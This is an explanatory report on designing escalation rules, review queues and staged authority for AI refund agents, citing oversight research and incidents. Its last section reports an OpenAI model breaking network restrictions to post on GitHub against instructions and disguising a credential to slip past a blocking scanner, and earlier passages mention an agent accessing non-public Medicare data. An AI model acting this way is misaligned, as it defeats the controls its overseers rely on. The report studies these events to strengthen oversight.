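When specialist help gets cheaper, agents should escalate more cases. If better case summaries reduce the specialist's cost from €4 to €1 a case, the line moves from 2.5 cases a day to 10, and some types of case that the agents used to handle should go to specialists instead. More capable agents have the opposite effect. If instructions for a better model cost only €2 a day per type of case, while a specialist still costs €4 a case, the line falls to one case every two days. The cases that agents still escalate will be the rare and awkward ones, so a manager who sees escalations fall by half shouldn't expect the specialists' work to fall by half.

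There is some evidence that human organisations work like this. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reviews research on American law firms in which more knowledgeable managers led larger teams, as the theory predicts. But lawyers usually know when they can't answer a question, and the basic theory assumes that someone who fails to solve a problem can recognise the failure and ask for help.

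Xu and colleagues instead assume that AI sometimes gives confident wrong answers, which people have to spend time checking and correcting. If AI does the routine work, the company does best with fewer junior staff who know more, because they have to recognise bad answers and settle them without calling on an expensive expert. If AI takes over part of the expert's role, help becomes cheaper and the junior staff can know less. Xu and colleagues also find that companies need more experts per worker at first and fewer only later, as the AI improves, so they warn against removing senior staff early. At the retailer, the staff who work beside the refund agents would need to know the returns policy better than the old refund clerks did. Xu and colleagues deduced their findings from a mathematical model and did not test them in companies.

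The top of an escalation chain need not be a person. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) compare a "basic" AI, which knows as much as workers did before AI was introduced, with an "advanced" one, which knows as much as specialists. Basic AI takes over routine work and moves some people to handling exceptions. With advanced AI, the least knowledgeable people take their problems to the AI, and some former specialists return to routine work. Ide and Talamàs also find that output is higher when AI can work by itself than when it can only advise, although the least knowledgeable people gain more from an AI that only advises. A new member of the retailer's staff might ask an agent about an unusual warranty, but a person must still be accountable for the decision.

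*The Turing Valley* (2024) models two kinds of knowledge, so that people and AI can each be better at one, rather than assuming that one party simply knows more. A hierarchy can then also combine what they know to solve problems that neither could solve alone. This seems to fit a refund department better. An agent can compare a claim with ten thousand earlier ones, but a warehouse worker can open the box, so it is sometimes better to escalate a claim to someone who has seen the item than to someone more senior.

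### How often agents stop to ask

Anthropic, which sells AI agents, has published the largest body of evidence on when agents consult people. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions. Some took place in Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session. The rest came through its public interface for developers, where it sees only separate actions by agents that other companies have built.

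In Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Both happened more often on harder tasks, but the agent's questions increased faster, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Half of its stretches of work lasted under about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

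Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

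Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 of the agent's stops and 500,000 interruptions. The lists below contain only the common reasons, so the percentages don't add up to 100%. The two halves of each row are unrelated.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
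| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In nearly a third of the interruptions, users supplied context or a correction. In at least some of these cases the agent presumably didn't know it was missing anything, so a rule that relies on low confidence wouldn't have triggered an escalation. The figures don't measure how many such cases the users also missed.

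In the developers' data, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, perhaps because nobody can approve every step of a long job. Overall, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none, so the figures for human involvement are upper limits. However, a customer's staff may have reviewed the results later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

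Anthropic admits that the agent may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked needless questions. Its records show how often the agent asked, but not how often it should have asked and didn't, which a manager needs to know. The comparison by experience has problems too. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before publication averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have differed from the rest from the start. They may also have taken on harder tasks, which alone would produce more interruptions. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may only reflect people adjusting their settings.

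The study covers one supplier's models from late 2025 to early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the developers' actions, and customer service for no more than a few percent. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and that supervision may develop differently where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. It concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells agents, although its later experiment on approval requests supports it. The sensible course for the retailer is to welcome the agents' questions but design the other triggers to work even if the agents never ask any.

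### When people have to tell other people

An escalation can also stall after a person has it. The Medicare incident is a well-documented example, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence. (Dates are Australian; some reports put the access on 18 June.)

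| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent gets non-public data from the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
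| 15 September | They confirm the problem, rate its impact "low", tell the national signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers hear of it | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

OpenAI did not know about the incident for the first 54 days. It found it only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after its agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face. The 29-day delay that followed is harder to excuse. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information, and to make sure that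 several parts of government knew.

During those 29 days, the portal stayed online with a fault that its operator didn't know about. Checking first prevents false alarms, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. But a first notice can state what the sender knows, what remains uncertain and when the next update will come. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since promised immediate notice and regular updates. OpenAI also apologised in its post *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

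The choice of recipient added another day and a half of delay. If OpenAI had taken silence to mean that the agency had no concerns, it would have been wrong, because nobody there had read the email. A sender with an urgent message should ask for an acknowledgement by a set time and try another channel if none comes.

Within the government, technical staff worked on the fault for days before the prime minister's office heard about it. That did not delay the repair, and "low" may have been a fair rating of the technical damage. But the incident was the first of its kind in Australia, and a minister would want to know about that even if the damage was slight. If a scale measures only damage, such cases will not be escalated far enough.

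Most companies' rules send a problem to the direct manager, which fails when the manager caused the problem. Suppose the support manager, whose bonus depends on keeping refunds low, tells the agents to refuse every first claim for a damaged parcel. A reviewer who notices would have to report it to the same manager, who also controls the reviewer's shifts. Such an order is easier to carry out with agents because the manager only has to change a line of text, whereas a dozen clerks would have to go along with it and one of them might object.

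Staff therefore need a second route to someone who doesn't report to the manager, such as an internal auditor. They should be able to use it without permission when the report concerns the manager's own decision, when the manager has let a deadline pass, or when the manager has told them to keep quiet. The manager must not be able to read, delay or close these reports, and the auditor should keep the sender's identity from the manager where possible. Some staff will use the route to reopen ordinary disagreements about a refund, and the auditor can send those back. The Medicare case supports using several channels, but it involved a slow report rather than a suppressed one, so it doesn't test this arrangement, and the argument for it rests on the manager's incentives.

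### The retailer's rules, and one disputed refund

The table below lists the retailer's escalation rules. The figures are invented. Whether staff can meet the deadlines depends on how many cases arrive. Every recipient also gets the customer's original messages and the agent's log.

| Trigger | Recipient | Further information | Time allowed | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, fire or smoke | Product safety officer | Photos, batch number, similar complaints | 30 minutes | The system takes the product off sale and calls the director on duty |
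| Suspected fraud | Fraud analyst | Linked accounts, cards and addresses | 1 working day | Payment stays on hold; the duty supervisor gets the case |
| Records conflict | Refund specialist | Both records and where they came from | 1 working day | No payment or refusal; the duty supervisor gets the case |
| Claim above €5,000 | Support manager | Warehouse confirmation and the first reviewer's opinion | 1 working day | Payment stays on hold; the deputy gets the case |
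| Instructions conflict and the ranking doesn't settle it | Support manager | Both texts, number of cases affected | 4 hours | Staff take over the affected cases; the deputy decides |
| Agent is unsure, or two attempts have failed | Refund specialist | What the agent tried, what is missing | 1 working day | No payment or refusal; the duty supervisor gets the case |
| A system refuses the agent's action twice | Duty supervisor | The blocked action and the original task | 1 hour | The agent loses access to the case; the support manager gets it |
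| New type of product or country, or a claim the policy doesn't cover | Refund specialist | The nearest policy rule, any earlier cases | 1 working day | No payment or refusal; the duty supervisor gets the case |
| Customer asks for a person or disputes a decision | Refund specialist who took no part in the decision | The decision, reason and policy version | 1 working day | The case stays open; the duty supervisor gets it and the customer gets a new date |
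| Refunds reach a daily limit | Support manager and deputy | Totals by reason, recent changes to instructions | 15 minutes | Refunds stay stopped; the duty supervisor gets the case |
| Report about the support manager, or the manager's instruction contradicts published policy | Internal auditor, with a copy to the finance director | The instruction's history, which the manager cannot edit | 1 working day | The finance director must take the case |
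| None: random sample of 40 confident decisions a day | Refund specialist | Order, delivery and warehouse records | 2 working days | The auditor sees the missed check in a weekly report |

A customer orders a games controller for €85 on 1 August, before its release. It arrives on 10 September. On Monday 21 September she reports that one button sticks and asks for her money back. The published policy allows 30 days from delivery, and she is on day 11.

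At 9 a.m. an agent refuses the claim because it counts 51 days from the order date, which is past the 30-day limit. The sum is under €100, so the refusal needs no approval. The records are consistent, the agent's confidence is high, and the claim doesn't look new, so nothing triggers an escalation.

The agent's reply explains how to reach a person, and at 9.20 the customer writes back that she has had the controller for less than two weeks. Her objection sends the case to Mara, now a refund specialist, who has one working day to answer. Mara is ill and doesn't answer, so at 9.20 on Tuesday the case moves to the duty supervisor and the customer gets a message with a new date. If silence had counted as agreement with the refusal, the system would have closed the case instead.

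The supervisor opens the delivery record, sees the mistake and pays the €85. She then checks the agents' instructions and finds a three-week-old instruction to count from the order date. In the log, she finds 62 other refusals on pre-ordered goods since then. Normally she would take a faulty instruction to the support manager, but the support manager wrote this one, and it contradicts the published policy. She therefore sends the case to the internal auditor, with a copy to the finance director.

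The support manager tells the auditor that the line was meant to stop claims on very old orders and that nobody had thought of pre-orders. This may well be true, but the auditor doesn't have to establish whether it is before acting. The finance director suspends the line that afternoon, and on Wednesday staff reopen the 62 claims, most of them from customers who had never complained.

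## Working out how many agents one person can oversee

The pre-order dispute waited a day because Mara was ill, but it could have waited just as long if she had been at work with too many other cases. Research on robot operators offers a way to estimate how much one person can handle.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can run at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns away. The other quantity is the effort of each intervention, which is mostly a matter of time, IT. Each robot takes up IT ÷ (NT + IT) of the operator's attention, so one person can run

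(NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a research agent can work alone for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of help. The agent takes a tenth of a person's time, so that person can oversee 45/5 + 1 = 10 such agents.

Hardly anyone will reach the limit of ten agents. If the person needs two minutes to remember what each agent was doing, a five-minute intervention takes seven minutes and the limit falls to seven agents. *Fan-out*, a 2004 paper by Olsen and Wood, divides interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, switching to its situation, solving the problem and giving the command. Olsen and Wood expect the time for choosing and switching to grow with the number of robots. If every additional agent adds half a minute to each five-minute intervention, the limit is six agents.

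The formula also assumes that the agents need help one after another. If they stop at random, several will sometimes be waiting at once. On the usual assumptions about random breakdowns, a person with ten of these agents would have about seven and a half working at any time, instead of the nine that the formula implies. The wait can be longer when agents share a fault. If a courier's database goes down and stops all ten at once, the last agent waits 45 minutes for help. Crandall and Cummings (2007) assume that robots perform independent tasks. The refund agents also handle separate claims, but they share instructions, a model and data sources, so they can easily fail together.

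Olsen and Wood found that neglect time was hard to measure. They first put a simulated robot at a random spot in a maze and timed how long it ran. This overestimated how long people would leave it alone, because they redirected robots that were heading for a dead end and gave short commands to robots they didn't trust. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which is the time from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. A manager can measure activity time from an agent's log. The result will depend partly on the supervisor, since experienced users of coding agents approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often.

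In their main experiments, people competed for prizes in groups of eight, each using 18 simulated robots to search a maze. With robots that stopped at every obstacle, people kept an average of 1.5 active. With robots that could plan a way around nearby obstacles, they kept 5.1 active, or 9.1 when the maze had fewer obstacles. A smaller screen that required scrolling cut the 5.1 to 4.0. The robots never crashed, so people probably trusted them more than they would trust real ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more accurate model than the common ones based on neglect time. A supplier's claim that one person can run 20 agents means little without details of the task and screen used to measure it.

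### How long a claim waits for a reviewer

The number of agents hardly matters for the refund department. Staff would have the same number of claims to review whether the retailer processed its 4,000 daily requests with ten copies of the agent or a hundred.

Suppose 200 requests a day need a review that takes two minutes on average. That makes 400 minutes of work, so one reviewer is busy for 83% of an eight-hour day. It sounds like a full but reasonable job. How long a claim waits depends on the share of the day the reviewer is busy, ρ, and the average review time, S:

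average wait = S × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

At 83%, the average wait is 10 minutes. At 95% it is 38 minutes, although the reviewer has only 28 more claims a day.

| Reviews a day | Share of the day the reviewer is busy | Average wait | Claims that wait over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 2 minutes | Almost none |
| 160 | 67% | 4 minutes | Under 1% |
| 200 | 83% | 10 minutes | 7% |
| 216 | 90% | 18 minutes | 20% |
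| 228 | 95% | 38 minutes | 45% |
| 240 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually all |

This is the simplest queueing model, called M/M/1. It assumes that claims arrive at random but at a steady average rate, that most reviews are short and a few are long, and that a single reviewer takes claims in order without a break. If every review took exactly two minutes, the waits would halve. Other departures from the model lengthen the waits. If the 200 claims arrive evenly around the clock instead of during the working day, about 133 will be waiting when the reviewer starts in the morning, which is nearly four and a half hours of work. A report of a fire has a 30-minute deadline, so it can't wait in the same queue.

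The two-minute estimate is the most doubtful. Mara, who caught most of the planted cases, typically took 2 minutes 50 seconds per decision. At her pace, 200 reviews would take almost nine and a half hours. Jonas, at nine seconds each, would finish in half an hour. A manager who plans for two minutes is in effect telling Mara to work more like Jonas. She may also catch fewer errors late in a long session, and at 95% she has hardly any time to rest.

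### A company where output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The per-developer figure below covers the 564 who were active for at least three months.

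| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. The extra work therefore got very little extra scrutiny from people. Among changes of similar size by the same author, those labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

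He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share that developers did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not rise as a share of the total. The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They don't claim that quality held up, because many defects, outages and maintenance problems never lead to a revert, and a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality if the review before merging has become lenient.

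The researchers' main estimate of the gain associated with AI use is about 1.5-fold, and they don't claim that AI doubled productivity. A count of pull requests doesn't measure the value of the added code. The exact effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The researchers treat their results as an upper limit, since the company was keen on AI and didn't cap spending on the tools.

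Still, the review figures are a warning for the retailer. If reviewers respond to a full queue by looking less closely, the waiting times on the manager's screen will stay short. The retailer would also get less warning than the software company, because a broken program tends to annoy someone, while a customer who receives a refund by mistake has no reason to report it.

### Who pays for the oversight

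McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of a banking customer-service agent's variable running costs. Tokens, the units of text that model suppliers charge for, frequently account for another 20 to 25%. These percentages leave out fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey attributes its cost figures to its own analysis and work with clients, but gives no sample or method for the oversight figure, so it shouldn't go into a budget unchecked.

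Oversight can also make up a large share of the cost when the total is small. In McKinsey's illustrative example of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee the work, but the total cost per customer still falls from $50–150 to $10–30.

The more useful number for planning is how many cases people will have to review. McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10 to 20% of agents' runs when a bank takes on new customers. The retailer's 200 reviews are only 5% of its requests. If the retailer reviewed 10% of requests at two minutes each, the work would take 13 hours a day. At 20%, it would take nearly 27 hours, enough to fully occupy more than three full-time reviewers.

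Managers also do some of the oversight, and this work is rarely counted as a cost. Gartner's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight* warns that agents could overwhelm already stretched managers unless companies give them time and authority for this work. Gartner recommends a "span-of-complexity audit" instead of a count of each manager's direct reports. In banking, according to American Banker's *Digital workers are coming. Managing them is a new challenge*, human managers directly supervise agents and must very frequently certify that the agents are performing as expected, work that a headcount would not capture.

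The opposing view is that agents let one manager lead more people. HR Leader's *Using AI to improve manager effectiveness* predicts that AI will take over some administrative tasks and leave more time for coaching. A company could instead use that time to give each manager a larger team. Staff who can get answers from an agent also need to ask their manager less often.

The survey evidence is inconclusive. Gartner (2026) found that 47% of managers say they are working harder than a year ago. In UNLEASH (2026), Gartner's Tony Guadagni takes this as a sign that AI has not yet reduced their workload as expected. But Gartner also mentions a fragile economy and geopolitical volatility among the pressures on business leaders, and the figure doesn't compare managers who have agents with those who don't.

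The two views can both be right, because they concern different parts of a manager's week. Suppose the support manager has 30 hours a week for supervision and each member of staff needs two hours, which allows a team of 15. If AI cuts that to an hour and a half, the team could grow to 20. But if looking after the agents takes nine hours a week, only 21 hours remain for people, enough for 14. The team can grow beyond 15 only if the agents take less than seven and a half hours of the manager's week. A company should measure how long managers spend on agents before it removes a layer of management.

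### When the review queue is full

The cheapest remedy is to review fewer claims, provided the manager drops the types of review that save the least money per minute. The formula for the approval threshold assumes reviewer time is available at a fixed cost, but when the queue is full, every review also delays another. Suppose reviewers catch half of the errors. Checking a €90 claim backed only by a photo, when 5% of such claims are wrong, saves €2.25 on average. Checking a €300 refund for an item the warehouse has scanned in, when 0.2% of such refunds are wrong, saves €0.30. If both checks take two minutes, the manager should drop the second, even though the refund is larger. McKinsey likewise advises companies to redesign work so that fewer exceptions arise and each takes less effort to review.

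With 228 claims a day, a second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the average wait from 38 minutes to about 35 seconds. The pair would be busy for less than half the day, or about two thirds of it at Mara's pace. The spare time lets them read the claims, though a finance director may call it waste. If the budget doesn't cover a second full-time reviewer, one who works only the busiest hours would still help a good deal.

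With sampling, a reviewer checks a few claims instead of every one, usually after the agents have acted. This works well for finding common faults. If a faulty instruction spoils 5% of the agents' decisions, a random sample of 40 a day has an 87% chance of including at least one spoiled decision. For a fault that affects one decision in 200, the chance is only 18% a day. The reviewer must also recognise the error. Sampling therefore suits small, reversible mistakes that repeat, but it can't replace approval of a €2,000 payment.

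Slowing the agents down can raise fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to run into trouble, so its operator can ignore it for longer, but the work may suffer. When Olsen and Wood cut the speed of one type of robot from 15 to 3, the number people kept active rose from 1.6 to 4.4. Multiplying robots by speed gives a rough measure of the ground they covered, which fell by almost half.

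Slowing down the retailer's agents would delay claims without reducing the number that need a person, because customers would send in just as many. A limit on the queue is more useful. When 30 claims are waiting for review, the agents stop preparing more of that kind and tell customers to expect a delay. The limit also prevents a faulty agent from overwhelming the reviewers.

### An AI supervisor

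The remaining option is to have an AI system manage the other agents. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) propose a "Manager Agent" that divides a goal into tasks, assigns them to people and agents, monitors progress and changes the plan when something goes wrong. They tested versions built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 20 simulated projects in which software played the human workers. They ran each project five times.

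One version reasoned step by step about what to do next. Another assigned every task at the start and then left the workers alone. A third picked its type of action at random, for comparison. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Version | Goals achieved | Constraints respected |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step management | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| All tasks assigned at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |

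The version that managed actively achieved less than the one that did no managing after the first step. Masters and colleagues suggest that managerial interventions can do harm. Delay was part of the problem, since tasks had to wait for simulated people to finish earlier ones. But the active version followed the rules more often, and a company that handles other people's money might accept slower work for that reason.

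OpenAI has released newer models since, so the scores may understate what an AI supervisor could do now. The simulated staff also never resented an instruction or knew something the plan had left out. More importantly for the retailer, the experiment tested how well agents plan and assign work, and an agent that does this poorly might still be good at spotting a bad refund.

Newer evidence on AI as a checker comes mainly from other fields. Work by He and colleagues shows that a company can extend automated review to most of its code within months, but they did not measure how many faults the automated reviewers caught. Two studies of scientific peer review examine review quality more closely. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct,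 so they added to what the human reviewers found. But the AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped with each other by 20.9%, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. The study recommends adding AI reviewers to a human panel rather than replacing the panel.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed participants in a trial of AI reviews at an AI conference. While 53.9% found the reviews useful, 49.4% agreed that the AI had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. These are opinions, some from authors judging reviews of their own papers.

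The overlap matters to anyone who plans to use layers of AI supervisors. Three independent checks that each catch half of the errors would together catch 87.5%, but if all three catch the same half, the company pays for three checks and still catches only 50%. Reviewing a scientific paper is very different from judging a refund, so the retailer would have to test its own checks with planted cases and see which cases all of them miss.

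An AI supervisor could reasonably start by sorting the review queue, grouping claims that seem to have the same fault, and finding the delivery record before a reviewer opens the case. If it sorts badly, some customers wait longer, but staff can fix the mistake the same day. Like any other agent, it would need an owner, who would have to find time each week to check it.

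## Widening or narrowing an agent's authority

The retailer set its approval threshold at €100 because nobody knew how often the new agents would be wrong. Every refund that staff check reduces that uncertainty, so after a few weeks the support manager will want to know whether the agents' record justifies a higher threshold. Holmström argues that each increase in autonomy is a new authorisation and needs its own evidence from the workflow it applies to. An agent shouldn't gain authority merely because it has been running for a year.

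### How much a clean record proves

Suppose staff check n refunds and find no errors. The agents may be very good, or they may have been lucky. If they get a share p of cases wrong, and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

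p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n cases with no errors, the 95% upper bound on an agent's error rate is 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a run of n cases with no errors would happen less than one time in 20.

The bound can go directly into the formula for the approval threshold. As before, the table assumes that a review costs €2 and catches half of the errors. The last column also assumes that staff check 40 refunds a day.

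| Checked refunds without an error | Error rate is probably below | Approval threshold | Days to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about €130 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 1% | €400 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about €1,330 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | €4,000 | 75 |

These thresholds are too high if the check misses errors. When a check catches only a share q of them, a clean record shows that q × p is below 3 ÷ n, so the upper bound on p rises to 3 ÷ (q × n). If reviewers catch half of the errors, 300 clean refunds support an error rate below 2%, and the threshold falls from €400 to €200. The retailer should therefore build the record with its best check, the call to the warehouse, even if it uses a cheaper one for daily work.

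The independence of the cases matters just as much. Three hundred refunds for the same recalled kettle model are closer to one case than to 300, because the agents made the same decision each time.

Requiring zero errors is also harsh, because an agent that gets 0.2% of refunds wrong has only a 55% chance of handling 300 without a mistake. The upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7 ÷ n after one error in n cases and about 6.3 ÷ n after two, so one error in 475 cases or two in 630 also supports a rate below 1%. The same agent would pass a 475-case test that allows one error about 75% of the time.

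The manager has to choose the number of cases before the count begins. Otherwise, the manager may be tempted to keep counting until the last 300 happen to be correct. An agent that gets 1% of cases wrong will produce a run of 300 correct ones after about 1,940 cases on average, which takes about ten days at 200 cases a day.

Justifying some permissions would take a longer track record than agents could realistically build. To show that the agents would delete the order records less than once in ten million cases, the retailer would need 30 million cases without a deletion, or about 20 years of refunds.

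### When the record does not carry over

The rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble the ones in the record. Besides the changes that already end the retailer's mandate early, Holmström would require a new approval when the agent is connected to another system or when the rate at which people override it shifts. The table gives a retesting rule for each of the main ways a record can mislead.

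| Problem | Why the old record may mislead | Retesting rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | It may fail at cases the old one handled well | Rerun a fixed set of past cases, including every known failure, then start the count again from zero |
| New tool | The record contains no uses of it | A person approves every use until 300 checked uses are clean |
| Larger sums | The record contains few large refunds, and large refunds attract more fraud | Count only cases from the price range under discussion |
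| Errors nobody looked for | A check of payments never finds a wrong refusal | List the kinds of error, plant some of each, and leave out of the claim any kind the check misses |
| Agent behaves differently when watched | The error rate in the checked cases is lower than in the rest | Choose cases at random after the agent has finished them |

The rule on larger sums limits what the retailer can do with the €4,000 threshold. The manager can learn very little about a €3,500 claim for a television and sound system from 3,000 clean refunds of about €40. If only two claims of that size arrive each week, collecting 300 would take nearly three years, so a person should keep approving them.

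New model versions can also prevent an agent from reaching the threshold. At 40 checks a day, a record of 3,000 refunds takes 75 days to build. If the supplier replaces the model every two months, the count returns to zero before it reaches 3,000. The retailer can check more cases a day, ask the supplier to keep the old version available for longer, or accept a lower threshold.

Small changes need a rule too. IMDA recommends formal change management because a minor change can have a large effect, especially in a complex system. But restarting every count whenever someone edits a sentence about gift cards would be excessive. It would probably be enough to rerun the fixed set of cases and restart the count for gift-card claims, provided the rerun shows no change elsewhere.

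An agent can behave differently when watched without being deceitful. A test may use tidy, invented messages, while real customers write in fragments and attach the wrong photo. A model could also respond to signs that a case is a test, such as an order number that doesn't exist. Reviewing finished cases chosen at random avoids both problems, because the cases are real and contained no sign that anyone would check them.

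### A staged release

IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually and continuing to monitor them, because nobody can anticipate every risk. The same approach works for extending an existing agent's authority. Suppose the retailer wants to raise the threshold from €100 to €400. As before, 200 requests a day fall in this range, and they average €200. If the agents get 1% of them wrong, dropping the review would save a net amount of about €200 a day.

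The trial starts without affecting customers. For two weeks the agents record what they would do with each request in the range, while staff decide the case without seeing the agents' answer. Two weeks is longer than the arithmetic requires, but it covers weekends and more than one delivery cycle. A specialist then checks a random 475 of the 2,800 cases against warehouse records, and the agents pass if they got no more than one wrong. At €5 a check, this costs about €2,400. The cases where staff and agents disagreed are also worth reading, since the staff will sometimes have been wrong.

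Such a trial can't show how people will respond once the agents' decisions lead to real payments. Fraudsters may discover that nobody checks claims under €400 and send more of them. The next stage is a limited release. The agents decide a random tenth of the claims on their own, about 20 a day, with a separate limit of €6,000 on the daily total. Staff check all 20 the following day. The tenth has to be random, because a manager who picked only the easiest claims wouldn't learn whether the agents can handle harder ones.

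If four weeks of this go well, the agents take over the whole range and staff check a random sample of payments afterwards. Staff check 40 payments a day for the next four weeks, then ten a day. Each check costs €5, so 40 checks cost €200 a day, which may use up everything the retailer saves in those four weeks.

Before the trial begins, the manager writes down the conditions for narrowing the agent's authority again. By the time something goes wrong, the reviewers will have other duties, the finance director will have counted the savings, and each error will look like an exception.

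| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Three or more wrong payments among the last 280 in the sample | The threshold returns to €100 the same day |
| Payments in the new range reach their daily limit twice in a week | The threshold returns to €100 until someone has found the reason |
| The model, tools or returns policy change | The threshold returns to €100 until the agents pass the retest |
| Staff fail to check the sample for a week | The threshold returns to €100 |
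| An agent gets round a control | All the agents lose access to payments until the owner and the engineers understand how |

At 40 checks a day, a sample of 280 payments takes a week. If the agents get 0.2% of payments wrong, a week's sample will contain three or more errors by chance about once a year. If the error rate rises to 2%, a week's sample has a 92% chance of containing three or more errors. At ten checks a day, the same sample takes four weeks, so doing fewer checks delays the warning.

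The duty supervisor should be able to lower the threshold immediately without anyone else's approval. Raising it again should require the owner's signature and a new record, because a needless reduction costs the retailer a few hundred euros a day, while a needless increase could cost far more before anyone notices.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI took authority away from an agent and then returned part of it. The company had given some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

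In one case the model was instructed to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging system. It was working on a benchmark, a public contest in training a small language model quickly, whose instructions were for entrants to post on the software site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on outside access, and posted on GitHub. In another case it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised the credential it was using so the scanner wouldn't detect it.

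OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity, and restored limited access.

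The replay is a sensible retest, and the retailer could copy it by keeping a record of every refund the agents got wrong. But it favours the new safeguards, because OpenAI used observed failures to design them. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same bad action in a replay, so a replay without the bad action may only mean that the problem did not come up.

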